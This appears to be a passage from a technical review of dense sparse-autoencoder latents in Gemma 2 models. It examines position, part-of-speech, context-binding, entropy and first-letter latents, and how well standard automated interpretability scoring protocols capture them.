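Sun and colleagues looked for such directions using Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope SAEs, which have about 16,000 latents at each layer of Gemma 2 2B. They ran the model on 5,000 texts of 1,024 tokens each and projected every activation vector onto each dense latent's decoder vector. They then computed the Spearman rank correlation between this projection and three distances: the number of tokens since the start of the text, since the last newline and since the last full stop. The last two approximate position in the paragraph and in the sentence.

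They classified a latent as tracking one of these positions if its correlation with that position was above 0.4 or below −0.4. They counted both signs because a latent that is strongest at the start of a sentence correlates negatively with distance from the last full stop, while its antipodal partner correlates positively. Latents for sentence and paragraph position were prominent before layer 10, and latents for position in the whole text appeared throughout the model.

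Sampling noise can't explain correlations of this size across 5.12 million tokens, and the position latents formed clear groups of outliers among the dense latents. But a correlation of 0.4 is modest, since position accounts for only 16% of the variance in ranks. Suppose a latent only just meets this threshold and fires on 20% of tokens, and its projection and position are related in the same way as two normally distributed variables. A scorer given every token's position could then separate the tokens the latent fires on from the rest with an AUC of about 0.7, and would get a simulation score of about 0.3, close to the median that Paulo and colleagues found for ordinary latents.

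Three latents from layer 5 illustrate the categories. Latent 4341 fires at the beginnings of sentences and also fires strongly on topic sentences, which the earlier workshop paper listed among the things dense latents respond to. Latent 8680 fires at the beginnings of paragraphs, and latent 697 tracks position in the whole text.

Sun and colleagues also added formatting newlines to a text to test whether the paragraph latent tracked distance from the last newline character. The added newlines did not affect the latent, so it seems to track real paragraph breaks. In text with many line breaks, the correlation with distance from the last newline therefore probably understates how well such latents track paragraphs. The sentence and paragraph categories are also hard to separate, since paragraphs usually end with a full stop, and latents that correlate with one distance tend to correlate with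 the other. Sun and colleagues suggest that some of these latents mix two related features.

### Why the test used projections

Sun and colleagues used projections because they expected the direction to encode position on every token, including those where the latent stays below its threshold. The latent's activation is zero on all of those tokens, so it contains no information about how they differ. Gao and colleagues' remark that TopK seemed to cut off the position latents in GPT-2 is consistent with this expectation.

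The size of the loss depends on density. Suppose the projection tracks position perfectly, with a rank correlation of 1, and the latent fires on the share p of tokens with the highest projections. If tied values share their average rank, the correlation between position and the latent's activation is

$$\rho_{\text{activation}} = \sqrt{1-(1-p)^3}$$

If only firing counts, and not its strength, the correlation is

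$$\rho_{\text{firing}} = \sqrt{3p(1-p)}$$

| Density | Correlation using activation strength | Correlation using firing only |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 0.3 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.17 |

At a density of 0.1, a latent's activations keep only half of its projection's correlation with position, whether measured by strength or only by firing. If the projection's correlation were 0.6, the latent's would be about 0.3, and it would fail the test. At a density of 0.99, activation strength keeps the full correlation, but firing alone keeps almost none of it. Detection and fuzzing ignore strength, so they would miss such a latent's relationship with position even if the scorer could see the whole text.

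Latent 697 is a real example. Neuronpedia lists its density as 99.1%, so the description "fires on any token" would be right 99% of the time without mentioning position. Standard detection and fuzzing couldn't be run on it, because there would be practically no windows where the latent doesn't fire.

A latent's density depends on the length of the text. Neuronpedia used prompts of 128 tokens, so the first token makes up 0.8% of each prompt, and the latent may be inactive on few other tokens. A hypothetical latent that fired on only the first 128 tokens of every text would have a density of 100% in those prompts, 12.5% in the 1,024-token texts that Sun and colleagues used, and 6.25% in texts of 2,048 tokens, where it would no longer count as dense.

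Neuronpedia's automatic labels for these latents can badly miss their relation to position. GPT-4o mini described latent 697 as "terms related to price dynamics and economic relationships". Neuronpedia lists latent 4341, which tracks the beginnings of sentences, with a density of 28.6% and the label "scientific terminology related to statistics and data analysis". Both labels seem to describe the subjects of a few texts that happened to activate the latent strongly, so a low score for either would be evidence against the label rather than the latent.

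The Neuronpedia page for latent 4341 also gives some independent support for the sentence reading. Among the tokens that the latent's direction makes less likely are a closing bracket with a full stop, a newline, "etc" and an ellipsis. Most of these tend to come at the end of a sentence, so a direction that marks the beginning of one should make them less likely. Sun and colleagues likewise expect position latents because predicting a full stop requires tracking how far into the sentence the text is. This evidence is weak, however, because the list doesn't account for what later layers do with the direction, and the tokens it makes more likely are mostly obscure fragments of code and foreign words.

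The right protocol depends on the kind of position:

- For sentence position, simulation or the original version of fuzzing could work, because a 32-token window usually includes a full stop. Detection would not, since nearly every window of prose also contains the beginning of a sentence and the scorer would answer yes to almost all of them.
- For paragraph position, simulation could work if the windows were long enough to include the paragraph break.
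- For position in the whole text, the scorer needs the text from its beginning, and simulation is the only one of the three standard tests that would use the gradual change in strength.

### Nouns, verbs and other meaningful words

Sun and colleagues also tested whether dense latents track parts of speech. They took 10,000 sentences, or about 200,000 tokens, from the Brown corpus, a collection of American English in which every word has a grammatical tag. They merged the tags into broad categories such as nouns and prepositions. For each latent and category, they computed the AUC for predicting whether the latent fires on a token from whether the token belongs to the category.

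When the predictor is a plain yes or no, this AUC is the average of the share of firing tokens that are in the category and the share of silent tokens that are outside it. The detection score uses the same formula, but for windows instead of single tokens.

Most single word categories predicted poorly when a dense latent would fire. Nouns and proper nouns together did fairly well, while verbs and function words such as articles, prepositions and conjunctions did worse. Sun and colleagues then combined nouns, proper nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs into a class of "meaningful words", which predicted firing with an AUC of about 0.8 for many dense latents in the early layers.

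An AUC of 0.8 can describe quite different latents. Suppose half of all tokens are meaningful words, and a latent with density p fires only on some of them. Every firing token is then in the class, but so are some of the silent ones, and the AUC is

$$1-\frac{0.5-p}{2(1-p)}$$

The highest AUC the class allows is 0.78 at a density of 0.1 and 0.81 at 0.2. An AUC of about 0.8 at these densities therefore means that the class covers every firing but is too broad. For a latent with a density of 0.5, the same AUC would mean that a fifth of its firings are outside the class and that it does not fire on a fifth of the words inside it.

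The too-broad case is probably the common one. In layers 0 to 4, Sun and colleagues found occasional spikes in the number of latents with densities just above 0.05 and 0.1, but no such spikes above 0.2 or 0.3. The latents in the spikes were largely part-of-speech latents, and the researchers attribute the spikes to variability in SAE training. Many of these latents therefore count as dense only because of where the cut-off lies, and another training run might have put them below it.

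Fuzzing is the standard test most likely to identify a latent of this kind. Suppose a latent has a density of 0.2 and fires independently on tokens, but only on meaningful words, and a perfect scorer is given the description "nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs". In fuzzing, the marks in an activating window are all on meaningful words, while six random marks in a silent window almost never all fall on meaningful words, so the score is close to 1. In detection, practically every window contains a noun or a verb, so the scorer always answers yes and the score is 0.5, which would make the description look worthless to someone who ran only that test. In simulation, the score is about 0.44 if the strength of the firings varies by half its mean.

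These latents may also not track word type exactly. Function words are among the most common words in English, so a latent that responded to less common tokens would also have a high AUC for meaningful words. One antipodal pair in layer 2 counts against that explanation. One of its latents fires on words that carry much of the meaning, while the other fires on function words such as "the", "in" and "a" but also on proper nouns, many of which are rare. The pair doesn't fit the "meaningful words" description exactly either, because that class includes proper nouns. A latent in layer 3, by contrast, fires selectively on proper nouns. Comparing each latent's AUC for word type with its AUC for token frequency would show how far the two explanations differ.

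*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) argues that many SAE latents are lexical or syntactic because much of each token's representation has to encode where the token is in the context and what comes next. The study trains SAEs on the average activation over a span of tokens, such as a whole conversation turn, which smooths away details that change from token to token. If the argument is right, these SAEs should have few latents for word type or position in the sentence. They could still have latents for position in a long conversation, since that changes little within a short turn.

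### The ten densest features in Anthropic's transcoder

In April 2025, Chen and Batson found plausible interpretations for six of the ten densest features in their cross-layer transcoder. Many of the ten concerned grammar or tokenization. The densest feature responded to content words, and others responded to newlines, commas, places where a sentence is unlikely to end, and possible ends of sentences or clauses. Before this, researchers at Anthropic had often assumed that dense features were uninterpretable noise or background activation.

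The content-word feature closely resembles the meaningful-word latents of Sun and colleagues, although it comes from a different model and a different kind of network. Chen and Batson compared it with two "phrase-level semantics" latents from the earlier workshop paper. They found no clear counterparts for their other features among that paper's dense SAE latents, which is not surprising given how different the tasks of SAEs and transcoders are.

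The six interpretations are the researchers' own readings, which Anthropic asks readers to treat like preliminary results shared at a lab meeting. Some are easier to trust than others. Anyone can check whether a feature fires on commas, but "unlikely to end a sentence" describes most words in most sentences, so it could seem to fit many different features. A better test would compare the feature's activation on each token with the probability the model gives to a full stop coming next.

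Any of the three standard tests could identify a feature that fires only on commas or only on newlines. If one token in 20 were a comma, about 19% of 32-token windows would contain none, which is enough for detection. Fuzzing is better for content words, for the same reason as with the meaningful-word latents. Simulation is best for likely and unlikely sentence endings, because nearly every window contains both and the scorer has to judge them token by token.

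Chen and Batson suspect that the other four features also have an interpretable role, because they did not split into rarer features in a dictionary of 30 million features. This is only weak evidence of meaning, since random variation along a direction would also lack recurring patterns for rarer features to pick out.

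## Dense latents whose meaning changes with the text

Sun and colleagues found dense latents in the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B that they call context-binding. These latents fire on long blocks of consecutive tokens. Within one text, the blocks on which a latent fires tend to share a subject, but the subject differs from text to text. A program can compute a token's position or word type without understanding the text, but no such rule is known for context-binding latents. They are the hardest case for the standard protocols, which give each latent a single description for all texts.

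The blocks are much longer than density alone would produce. A latent that fired independently on a fifth of all tokens would stay on for an average of 1.25 tokens. To measure the clustering, Sun and colleagues divided each latent's average run length by the length expected from independent firing. They did not count latents as context-binding if position alone could explain the blocks.

### One pair in several texts

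Latents 7541 and 2009 in layer 12 form an antipodal pair. In a text about a casino, 7541 fires on facts about the casino and 2009 fires on passages about looking for a buyer. In another text, 7541 fires on healthcare and 2009 on a press conference.

Sun and colleagues show the same pattern in other pairs. In layer 13, latent 15275 fires on children's mental health in one text and on promotions at Dave & Buster's, a restaurant and arcade chain, in another. Its partner, latent 11449, fires on mentions of a podcast in the first text and on financial measures in the second. The active latent in a pair often switches when the main topic or entity changes. Sun and colleagues suggest that these directions may act as "registers" that track whatever concept is active.

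It is easy to read too much into these examples. An article about the sale of a casino is about a casino throughout, so someone who has already seen where each latent fires has a lot of freedom in naming the two subjects. The researchers therefore tested whether the directions affect what the model writes.

### The steering experiment

For each antipodal pair, the experiment had four steps:

1. Gemma 2 2B read a passage of at least 400 tokens from RedPajama, a public collection of training text. The passage ended after a newline.
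2. The researchers collected the phrases in that passage where either latent fired on at least five tokens in a row.
3. The model continued the passage without steering. A judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, decided whether the continuation was more like the first latent's phrases, more like the second's, or unclear.
4. The model wrote two more continuations, one steered towards each latent, and the judge classified them in the same way.

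Steering changed the activation vector x at the last token while the model generated text. To steer towards latent i, the researchers replaced x with

$$x' = x - QQ^{\top}x + 2a_i d_i$$

The columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors that span the pair's two decoder vectors, d_i is the decoder vector of latent i, and a_i is its earlier activation in the same passage. The subtraction removes what the model had represented along the pair's directions, and the last term adds the chosen latent at twice its earlier activation.

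A flip is a steered continuation that gets a different verdict from the unsteered one. It is correct if the new verdict matches the direction of steering. Sun and colleagues counted only flips because the unsteered continuation may already favour one of the two subjects. They classified a pair as context-binding if more than 75% of its flips were correct. In the layer 13 pair above, 81.5% of flips were correct.

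If steering only disturbed the model, at most half of the flips should be correct. Any general drift towards one latent's phrases would count as correct when steering towards that latent and as wrong when steering towards the other. Removing the pair's directions can't explain a higher share either, because both steered continuations include that step. The researchers plotted pairs with at least 40 flips. If flips are independent, 30 or more of 40 would be correct by chance about once in 900 tries. This is good evidence that, for the best pairs, the direction of steering affects what the model writes about.

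The share of correct flips does not show how often steering works. If 1,000 steered continuations produced 50 flips and 40 of them were correct, the pair would score 80% even though steering left 95% of the verdicts unchanged. Doubling the earlier activation may also take the model outside its normal range, so the effect in ordinary text could be smaller.

### Examples from the same text and from other texts

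Sun and colleagues also had the judge compare the continuations with phrases from other texts in which the same latents fire. They report results for the 11 pairs that did best in the flip test, all from layers 12 to 17. Across these pairs, the judge answered "unclear" in 2.4% to 5.1% of cases when the phrases came from the same text, and in 53.1% to 79.8% when they came from other texts. For the casino pair, the figures were 4.3% and 71.1%.

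Part of this gap would probably appear for any latent. The continuation of an article about a casino is likely to mention the casino, so it is easier to compare with phrases from the same article than with phrases about healthcare or podcasts. Running the test on a pair with a known, fixed meaning, such as one that tracks sentence position, would show the size of this effect. If the judge's answers were equally uncertain for that pair, the gap would be weak evidence that a latent's meaning changes.

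The researchers found a similar contrast in written explanations. They gave Gemini five examples of latent 7541 firing, taken either from one text or from different texts, and asked for a description. Examples from one text produced specific descriptions, such as "References to the Beautiful Creatures book series" and "Mentions of the band Greta Van Fleet or their music", while examples from different texts produced general ones, such as "Lists or enumerations of related items or concepts". One of the ten published same-text descriptions was also general, covering past events or states of being, often negative ones.

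Sun and colleagues acknowledge that an explanation of any latent may overfit the text its examples come from. Five examples of a comma latent firing in an article about a band would all be about the band. Anthropic found this problem in one of its transcoders, where several features seemed to be about making bombs when researchers looked at examples from an open-source dataset. More varied prompts showed that one of these features also fired on code and usernames containing "bomb" and on the bomb emoji. A username containing "bombay" activated it more strongly than any of the original examples. The feature's meaning was broader than its label, but it could have been the same in every text.

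The vague descriptions of 7541 are therefore more informative than the specific ones. A latent with a simple fixed meaning should get a similar description from each varied set of examples, as a comma latent presumably would. The ten published descriptions of 7541 based on different texts include negative events, being in control and particular curricula. Four of them, however, are different wordings of the same idea, that the text refers to a specific concept or entity. This may hint at a shared property, or it may be what a language model writes when five excerpts have nothing else in common. Scoring that description on new text would help tell which.

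### Why pooled examples produce a vague description

The standard pipeline pools examples from many texts, so its explanation of a context-binding latent will nearly always be vague. The 10 million tokens that Paulo and colleagues used make about 39,000 sequences of 256 tokens. If a latent's activating windows are spread evenly over these sequences, the chance that at least two of 40 randomly chosen windows come from the same one is about 2%. The explainer therefore almost always gets 40 windows from 40 different sequences, usually on almost as many subjects. The prompt rules out a list, so the explanation has to leave out the subjects, which are the only specific details it could have included.

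A specific description would score no better, because it would miss nearly all the activating windows. "Facts about a casino" might fit one in a hundred of them, for a detection score of 0.505. Even a description that fit a tenth of them would score only 0.55.

If the description were instead the one Sun and colleagues have in mind, "whatever the text is currently about", the scorer would mark both activating and non-activating windows as matches, because every window of ordinary prose is about something. It would then score 0.5. To do better, it would need the rest of the text to identify which of the text's subjects belongs to which latent.

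A fairer protocol would describe the latent separately for each text. The explainer would read blocks from the first part of an article, and the scorer would use the description to predict where the latent fires in the rest. This test needs a baseline because neighbouring passages tend to share a subject, so a description of any long block, even one chosen at random, would score fairly well on nearby text. The evidence would be how far the real latent outscored artificial latents with randomly chosen blocks of the same lengths.

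### A slot or an unnamed property

The results have two main interpretations. The model may reuse the pair's direction as a slot, which it binds to a different subject in each text. Alternatively, each latent may have one abstract meaning in every text, which nobody has managed to name.

In the casino pair, latent 7541 may mark the lasting subject matter of a text, and latent 2009 the event that the text reports. This fits both the text about the casino and the search for a buyer and the one about healthcare and the press conference. But it is nearly always possible to find a description that fits two texts, so this one would need testing on new articles.

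The steering experiment fits both readings. If 7541 always meant "subject matter", steering towards it in the casino article would produce facts about the casino, and the judge would count a correct flip. The judge might still be unable to match that continuation to phrases about healthcare. Sun and colleagues say it is difficult to rule out a general but uninterpretable feature. They prefer the slot reading because steering brings up specific ideas from the passage. An abstract property could do that too, since the model takes its details from the passage in either case.

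Another possibility is that latent 7541 combines several features with fixed meanings, such as one for gambling and one for medicine. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* reports unstable axes, which would allow for such a mixture. The latent would then seem to change meaning from text to text, even though the meaning of each feature stayed the same.

Following one subject, such as casinos, through many texts could distinguish these possibilities. If 7541 is a mixture that includes gambling, casinos should consistently activate it and not 2009. If it has an abstract meaning such as "subject matter", the latent that casinos activate should depend on their role in the article, and rewriting the article to change that role should change the latent. If the pair is a slot, casinos should activate 7541 in some articles and 2009 in others, even when their role is the same.

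An antipodal pair represents roughly one number at each token. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) finds in a simple model that two opposite latents are the optimal code for a single dense variable. One number is enough to mark a passage as belonging to subject A or subject B, but it can't practically distinguish between thousands of possible subjects, such as a casino or a press conference. The model would have to get what A stands for from somewhere else, most likely the earlier text.

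### Evidence from research on binding

Language models do use markers of this kind. Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt, whom Sun and colleagues cite, found that models keep track of statements such as "the cup is blue and the bowl is green" by attaching a shared binding ID to each object and its colour. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, studied texts in which a cup is blue in reality but green in a painting. In the small model Qwen2.5-3B, changing a subspace of at most four dimensions controlled which colour the model gave. A subspace trained on one kind of context, such as beliefs, also worked for others, such as fiction or the past. The subspace selects which value to read and the model retrieves that value from the earlier text, which is how a one-dimensional slot would have to work.

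In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) report evidence of a different kind of slot. They gave Qwen3-32B lists of eight characters, each with one of 15 traits, and trained probes to read the traits from the model's activations. They found one set of directions for the current character's traits and another, largely perpendicular set for the previous character's. The model reuses both sets as the list goes on. Because each slot has separate directions for different traits, a single antipodal pair could not be a slot of this kind, and a direction can have a fixed description, such as "the current character is brave".

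Bogdan and Lindsey also found that the model doesn't use everything a probe can read. A probe can read a character's trait from the next character's tokens, but altering that information there had almost no effect on whether the model said that someone in the list had the trait. The steering result for dense latents is stronger evidence than a probe result would be, because it shows an effect on the output.

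Gemma 2 2B itself seems to have several ways of binding. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) tested its instruction-tuned version on lists of related entities. A position-based mechanism dominated for groups early and late in the list, while two others took over in the middle. A slot for the current subject is therefore plausible in this model, but it would be only one of several possible explanations for how the model distinguishes subjects.

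Two recent methods could test the slot reading more directly. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) describes a cleaner flip experiment. A prompt lists two entities with one attribute each, then asks for the attribute of one of them. The researchers subtract the average vector for "first pair" and add the one for "second pair", or the reverse, and count how often the model gives the other entity's attribute. They estimate the vectors on half of the entities and test them on the other half. The test needs no judge because the right answer is known in advance, and success on the held-out entities can't depend on the meanings of the entities used to estimate the vectors.

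The other method examines attention, in which a token takes information from earlier tokens whose key vectors match its query vector. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) found that keys and queries align in a subspace that represents the order of entities, and altered the keys within it. If latents 7541 and 2009 mark two subjects, similarly altering the keys along the latents' shared line should redirect attention from one subject's passages to the other's. Sun and colleagues leave the circuits around these latents to future work.

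In longer conversations, it can be hard to rule out that a direction has a fixed meaning. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found a direction in Gemma 3 27B that separated true from false answers. When they told the model that it was "opposite day", the true and false answers swapped sides. The direction could have meant "the answer expected here" all along, so they fitted a new one that still separated true from false answers on opposite day. In a conversation about whether the model was conscious, answers on that topic swapped sides along the new direction too, while answers to general science questions mostly did not. This makes a change of meaning more plausible, but the new direction might still track some other fixed property, such as whether the model would give that answer in its current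 role.

### Features that change slowly

Firing in long blocks is weak evidence for either reading, because much of a model's activation changes slowly across tokens. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) found that the previous 500 tokens can account for up to 80% of the variance in a token's activation vector. They note that standard SAEs ignore this continuity by treating tokens as independent. A latent along almost any slowly changing direction would fire in blocks, whatever that direction represented.

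Some newer SAEs are designed to find features that change slowly over a text. In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) reserved a fifth of an SAE's latents for high-level features and trained them to have similar activations on neighbouring tokens. They tested the method on Gemma 2 2B at layer 12, the layer that contains the casino pair. When they joined passages from Newton's *Principia*, a genetics question and the *Bhagavad Gita*, the active features changed at the boundaries and matched the content of each passage. The model can therefore represent the current subject with many features that each have a fixed meaning, without a reusable slot. It could also have such a slot, and features found by this objective may not be typical. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* notes that conceptual features in ordinary SAEs often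 fire at scattered positions instead of in smooth blocks.

Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, let training decide how long each feature should last. Each latent has a state h that carries over from one token to the next. The state is a fading sum of the latent's activations a on the current token and all earlier ones:

$$h_t = (1-\lambda)\sum_{k=0}^{t-1}\lambda^{k}\,a_{t-k}$$

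Here k counts tokens back from the current one, and λ is a number between 0 and 0.999, learned separately for each latent. At λ = 0.99, an activation's contribution to the state halves every 69 tokens, so even a latent that fires rarely can have a lasting effect. In text that switched between subjects, the states of the slowest latents predicted the current subject nearly as well as latents chosen using subject labels. Luo and colleagues also used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B.

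The slow latents were harder to explain automatically. In a test based on the method of Bills and colleagues, the slowest 1% scored 0.79 on Gemma and the fastest half scored 0.89. On Pythia-160M, the scores were 0.84 and 0.93. Luo and colleagues attribute this gap to a mismatch between persistent features and a test focused on specific tokens. They scored only the activations, not the states, and slower latents tend to fire on punctuation and conjunctions. An explainer shown marked commas could easily miss that the latent's state tracks the subject of the text.

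## Dense latents described by their effect on the output

Steering context-binding latents revealed more about them than reading the text they fire on. Other latents fire on text with no simple pattern but have an effect that is easy to describe. Paulo and colleagues found one in layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B that makes the model write words related to reputation. It fires where such a word is likely to come next, which can happen in many kinds of passage, and its description scores only 0.6 in detection.

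A scorer can predict where this latent fires only by working out what the model is about to write, which means approximating everything the model computes up to layer 32. Describing the latent's effect is easier, because an explainer only has to notice what the promoted words have in common. Paulo and colleagues call such latents output features, and expect descriptions of their effects to stay simple even in models whose computations are too complex to approximate.

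In Gemma 2 2B, Sun and colleagues found that the share of dense latents is stable from layer 5 to layer 23, then rises in the last two layers. In the final layer, layer 25, they identified two large groups of dense latents that relate to the output.

### Directions the unembedding almost ignores

After the last layer, the model turns the residual stream vector into a prediction. A normalisation step, RMSNorm, rescales the vector to a standard size. The unembedding matrix W_U then converts it into one number per vocabulary token, called the token's logit, and a final function turns the logits into probabilities.

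Some directions in the residual stream affect the logits much more than others. The singular value decomposition (SVD) ranks them by writing the matrix as

$$W_U = U \Sigma V^{\top}$$

The columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors in the residual stream, and Σ contains one singular value for each, from largest to smallest. Moving the residual stream vector one unit along a column changes the logits by a vector whose length is that column's singular value, so the last columns affect the logits least. Sun and colleagues call the span of these last columns a quasi-nullspace, and cite Nicola Cancedda's 2024 finding that it holds a substantial part of the residual stream vector's length.

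An SAE's training loss counts errors along these directions as much as any others, so Sun and colleagues expected some dense latents to reconstruct them. They measured the fraction of each latent's encoder vector e_i that lies in the space of the last k columns:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{\sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{k} (u_{-j}\cdot e_i)^2}}{\|e_i\|}$$

Here u₋₁ is the last column, u₋₂ the one before it, and so on. The formula in the paper leaves the dot products unsquared, probably by mistake, so it doesn't give a fraction of the length. The paper uses the last 10 of the 2,304 columns and counts a latent as aligned if α₁₀ is above 0.2. A random vector would score about 0.065, so latents rarely pass by chance. The cut-off is still lenient, because a latent that only just passes has 96% of its squared length outside the ten directions.

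At layer 25, 99.6% of latents were below the cut-off. Of those above it, 75% were dense, and these made up 40% of all the dense latents in the SAE. Roughly 60 of the SAE's about 16,000 latents were therefore aligned, and a little over 40 of those were dense.

The usual evidence, when a latent fires and which tokens it promotes, doesn't help to describe these latents. Sun and colleagues found their firing patterns hard to interpret, and the tokens they promote most are typically ones the model rarely saw in training. Any direction has a list of most promoted tokens, but the list means little if the direction hardly changes the logits.

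### How an ignored direction can change the output

A direction that the unembedding ignores can still affect how certain the model is. The usual measure of uncertainty is the entropy of the predicted probabilities p_v over all tokens v:

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v$$

Entropy is close to zero when one token is almost certain and high when many tokens are plausible. A larger component along an ignored direction makes the whole vector longer, so RMSNorm divides everything by a larger number. This shrinks all the logits and makes the probabilities more even, which raises the entropy.

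Suppose three tokens have logits of 4, 2 and 0. The first has a probability of 87%, and the entropy is 0.44. Removing an ignored component that makes up 36% of the vector's squared length leaves the vector 80% as long, so RMSNorm makes every logit 1.25 times as large. The first token's probability rises to 92% and the entropy falls to 0.30, although the removed component does not favour any token.

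In 2024, Alessandro Stolfo, Ben Wu and colleagues described "entropy neurons", which regulate a model's confidence through this mechanism. Both later worked on the dense latents study, which tested whether some of these latents track the same signal.

The researchers fixed the residual stream's projection onto a latent's decoder vector at the same value on every token, which removes any information along that direction. They measured how the entropy of the model's predictions changed across 10,000 tokens of web text. They did this for the latents with α₁₀ above 0.3, taking one from each antipodal pair, and for 50 random latents.

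Some of the aligned latents changed entropy much more than the random ones did. Latent 14325 had by far the largest effect, and removing its direction lowered entropy. When the researchers repeated the test with RMSNorm's divisor frozen at its original value, the change was much smaller. No layers follow layer 25, so the direction can affect the output only through the logits directly or through the divisor. Much of this latent's effect therefore goes through the divisor.

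The combined activation of latent 14325 and its antipodal partner, 13748, also correlated strongly with entropy, so "how unsure the model is about the next token" is a reasonable description of the pair. This description would suit simulation better than detection, as would the descriptions of likely and unlikely sentence endings.

The comparison with random latents is weaker evidence than the result with the frozen divisor because, as in the retraining experiment, the control is not matched for variance. Removing a rare latent's direction would probably barely change the vector's length. Part of the correlation is also automatic, since a larger component along an ignored direction raises entropy. The experiment shows that this direction affects the model's certainty, but it is less clear that the model learned the direction for that purpose.

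Other aligned latents had a negligible effect on entropy. Sun and colleagues speculate that some of them track attention sinks, which are tokens that attract a lot of attention regardless of their content. There is no attention after layer 25, so such a signal would be left over from earlier layers, and researchers would have to test its role in those layers. The 40% figure therefore counts dense latents that point partly into the quasi-nullspace, and a smaller share has a demonstrated role.

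### Latents for a first letter

Sun and colleagues found the second group by multiplying each latent's decoder vector by the unembedding matrix, which gives the latent's contribution to every token's logit. For each latent, they listed the 100 tokens whose logits it raised most and the 100 whose logits it lowered most. They included a latent if at least 90% of the tokens in either list began with the same character, ignoring any leading space.

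At layer 25, 114 latents qualified, and 21 of them were dense. These 21 made up about 20% of the SAE's dense latents, so the two groups together could cover up to 60% of the layer's dense latents. First-letter latents were dense only in the final layer.

| Latent | Letters | Density | Share of 100 tokens | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15287 | R | 0.16 | 98% | RI, rb, RS |
| 30 | T | 0.16 | 99% | TT, TC, tc |
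| 2651 | U | 0.11 | 93% | UA, UT, UF |
| 357 | B, often BR | 0.006 | 91% | Br, Bra, br |
| 12114 | S, often SL | 0.006 | 95% | SL, sl, Slide |

Ninety out of 100 tokens would practically never share a first letter by chance. The lists should also closely match the latents' real effects, because only normalisation and the unembedding follow layer 25.

The densities of these latents help explain why the text they fire on would look patternless. The latent for R fires on 16% of tokens, but far fewer English words begin with R. If 2% of next tokens began with R, at most one in eight of the latent's firings could come just before one. The latent may also fire where such a word is possible, or it may make these tokens less likely where they would be wrong. An explainer looking at the marked tokens would rarely see a word beginning with R among them or right after them.

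The narrower latents, for pairs of letters such as BR, fire about 25 times less often. Sun and colleagues attribute this to feature splitting, in which an SAE divides one broad feature among several specific latents. These latents are a useful comparison group because 93 of the 114 have the same kind of role but are not dense. Scoring all 114 with the standard pipeline would help separate the effect of density from the effect of having a role in the output. If the sparse ones also scored near chance, density would not be the main problem.

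### Scoring a description of an effect

Paulo and colleagues designed intervention scoring for latents that are easier to describe by their effects on the output. For each latent, they take 40 prompts on which it fires, sampled evenly from weak to strong activations, and cut each prompt off where the latent first fires. They then add a multiple of the latent's decoder vector to the residual stream at the final token. For ten of the prompts, they give the explainer the tokens whose probabilities rose most, and it writes a short summary of what the latent promotes.

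The other 30 prompts test the summary. The model continues each prompt by up to eight tokens, once with the intervention and once without. The scorer reads a continuation, followed by a sentence saying that the passage contains "an amplified amount of" something, and estimates how likely the description is to complete that sentence. The explainer and scorer are both Llama 3.1 8B. The intervention score is

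$$S = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{i\sim G_I(x)}\big[\log p(z \mid i)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{g\sim G(x)}\big[\log p(z \mid g)\big]\Big]$$

where x is a prompt, z is the description, and i and g are continuations with and without the intervention. If the scorer gives "reputation" a probability of 4% after the altered text and 1% after the unaltered text, that prompt contributes log 4, or about 1.39. A score of zero means that the altered text makes the description no easier to predict.

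A strong enough intervention can make almost any latent look interpretable. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, show an example from Gemma 2 in which a moderate push on one latent produced a sentence about a girl's messy hair, while a strong one made the model write "hair" over and over. The repeated text is easier to describe, but only because the intervention overwhelmed everything else. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare interventions of equal strength, where strength is the average change in the model's next-token probabilities:

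$$\sigma = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[D_{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_I(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The KL divergence D_KL is zero when the intervention leaves the probabilities unchanged, and it grows as the new probabilities differ more from the original ones. For each latent, a search adjusts the multiple until the strength is within about 10% of a chosen target.

At layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B, latents from the trained SAE scored higher than latents from a random SAE, and their own descriptions scored higher than descriptions shuffled between latents. Fuzzing tests a description based on the text a latent fires on, while intervention scoring tests one based on the latent's effect on the output. The two scores had a slight negative correlation, so latents with low fuzzing scores tended to have effects that were a little easier to describe.

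Paulo and colleagues do not break this result down by density. The correlation also depends on the layer. It was weak in early layers, where all the intervention scores were low, and in the last layer, for unclear reasons. Since the correlation is slight even at layer 32, a low fuzzing score on its own is poor evidence that a latent has a describable effect. Many latents combine a low fuzzing score with a high intervention score, which is the more useful finding.

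Intervention scoring has an advantage for dense latents because it needs no text where the latent is inactive. But cutting prompts off at the first firing would leave very little text. If a latent has a one-in-five chance of firing on each token, independently of the others, it first fires on the fifth token on average. By comparison, a latent that fires once at a random place in a 64-token prompt leaves about 32 tokens. The model could continue a five-token prompt in so many ways that the scorer would need many more samples to detect an effect.

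The test should work best for first-letter latents. "Words beginning with R" fits the scorer's sentence, although the scorer would have to notice first letters in eight tokens of text. Latent 14325 would be harder to score because changing the model's certainty doesn't promote any particular kind of word. A context-binding latent would promote something different for each prompt, so no single description of its effect would work either.

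### What later work adds

Since 2025, several studies have compared what activates latents with how they affect the output. Arad and colleagues gave latents in Gemma 2 an input score and an output score. The input score is the share of a latent's most strongly activating tokens that are also among the 20 tokens its decoder vector promotes most. The output score measures how much amplifying the latent after the neutral prompt "In my experience," raises the probability of those promoted tokens. Latents rarely scored high on both. Input scores were highest in early layers and output scores in late ones.

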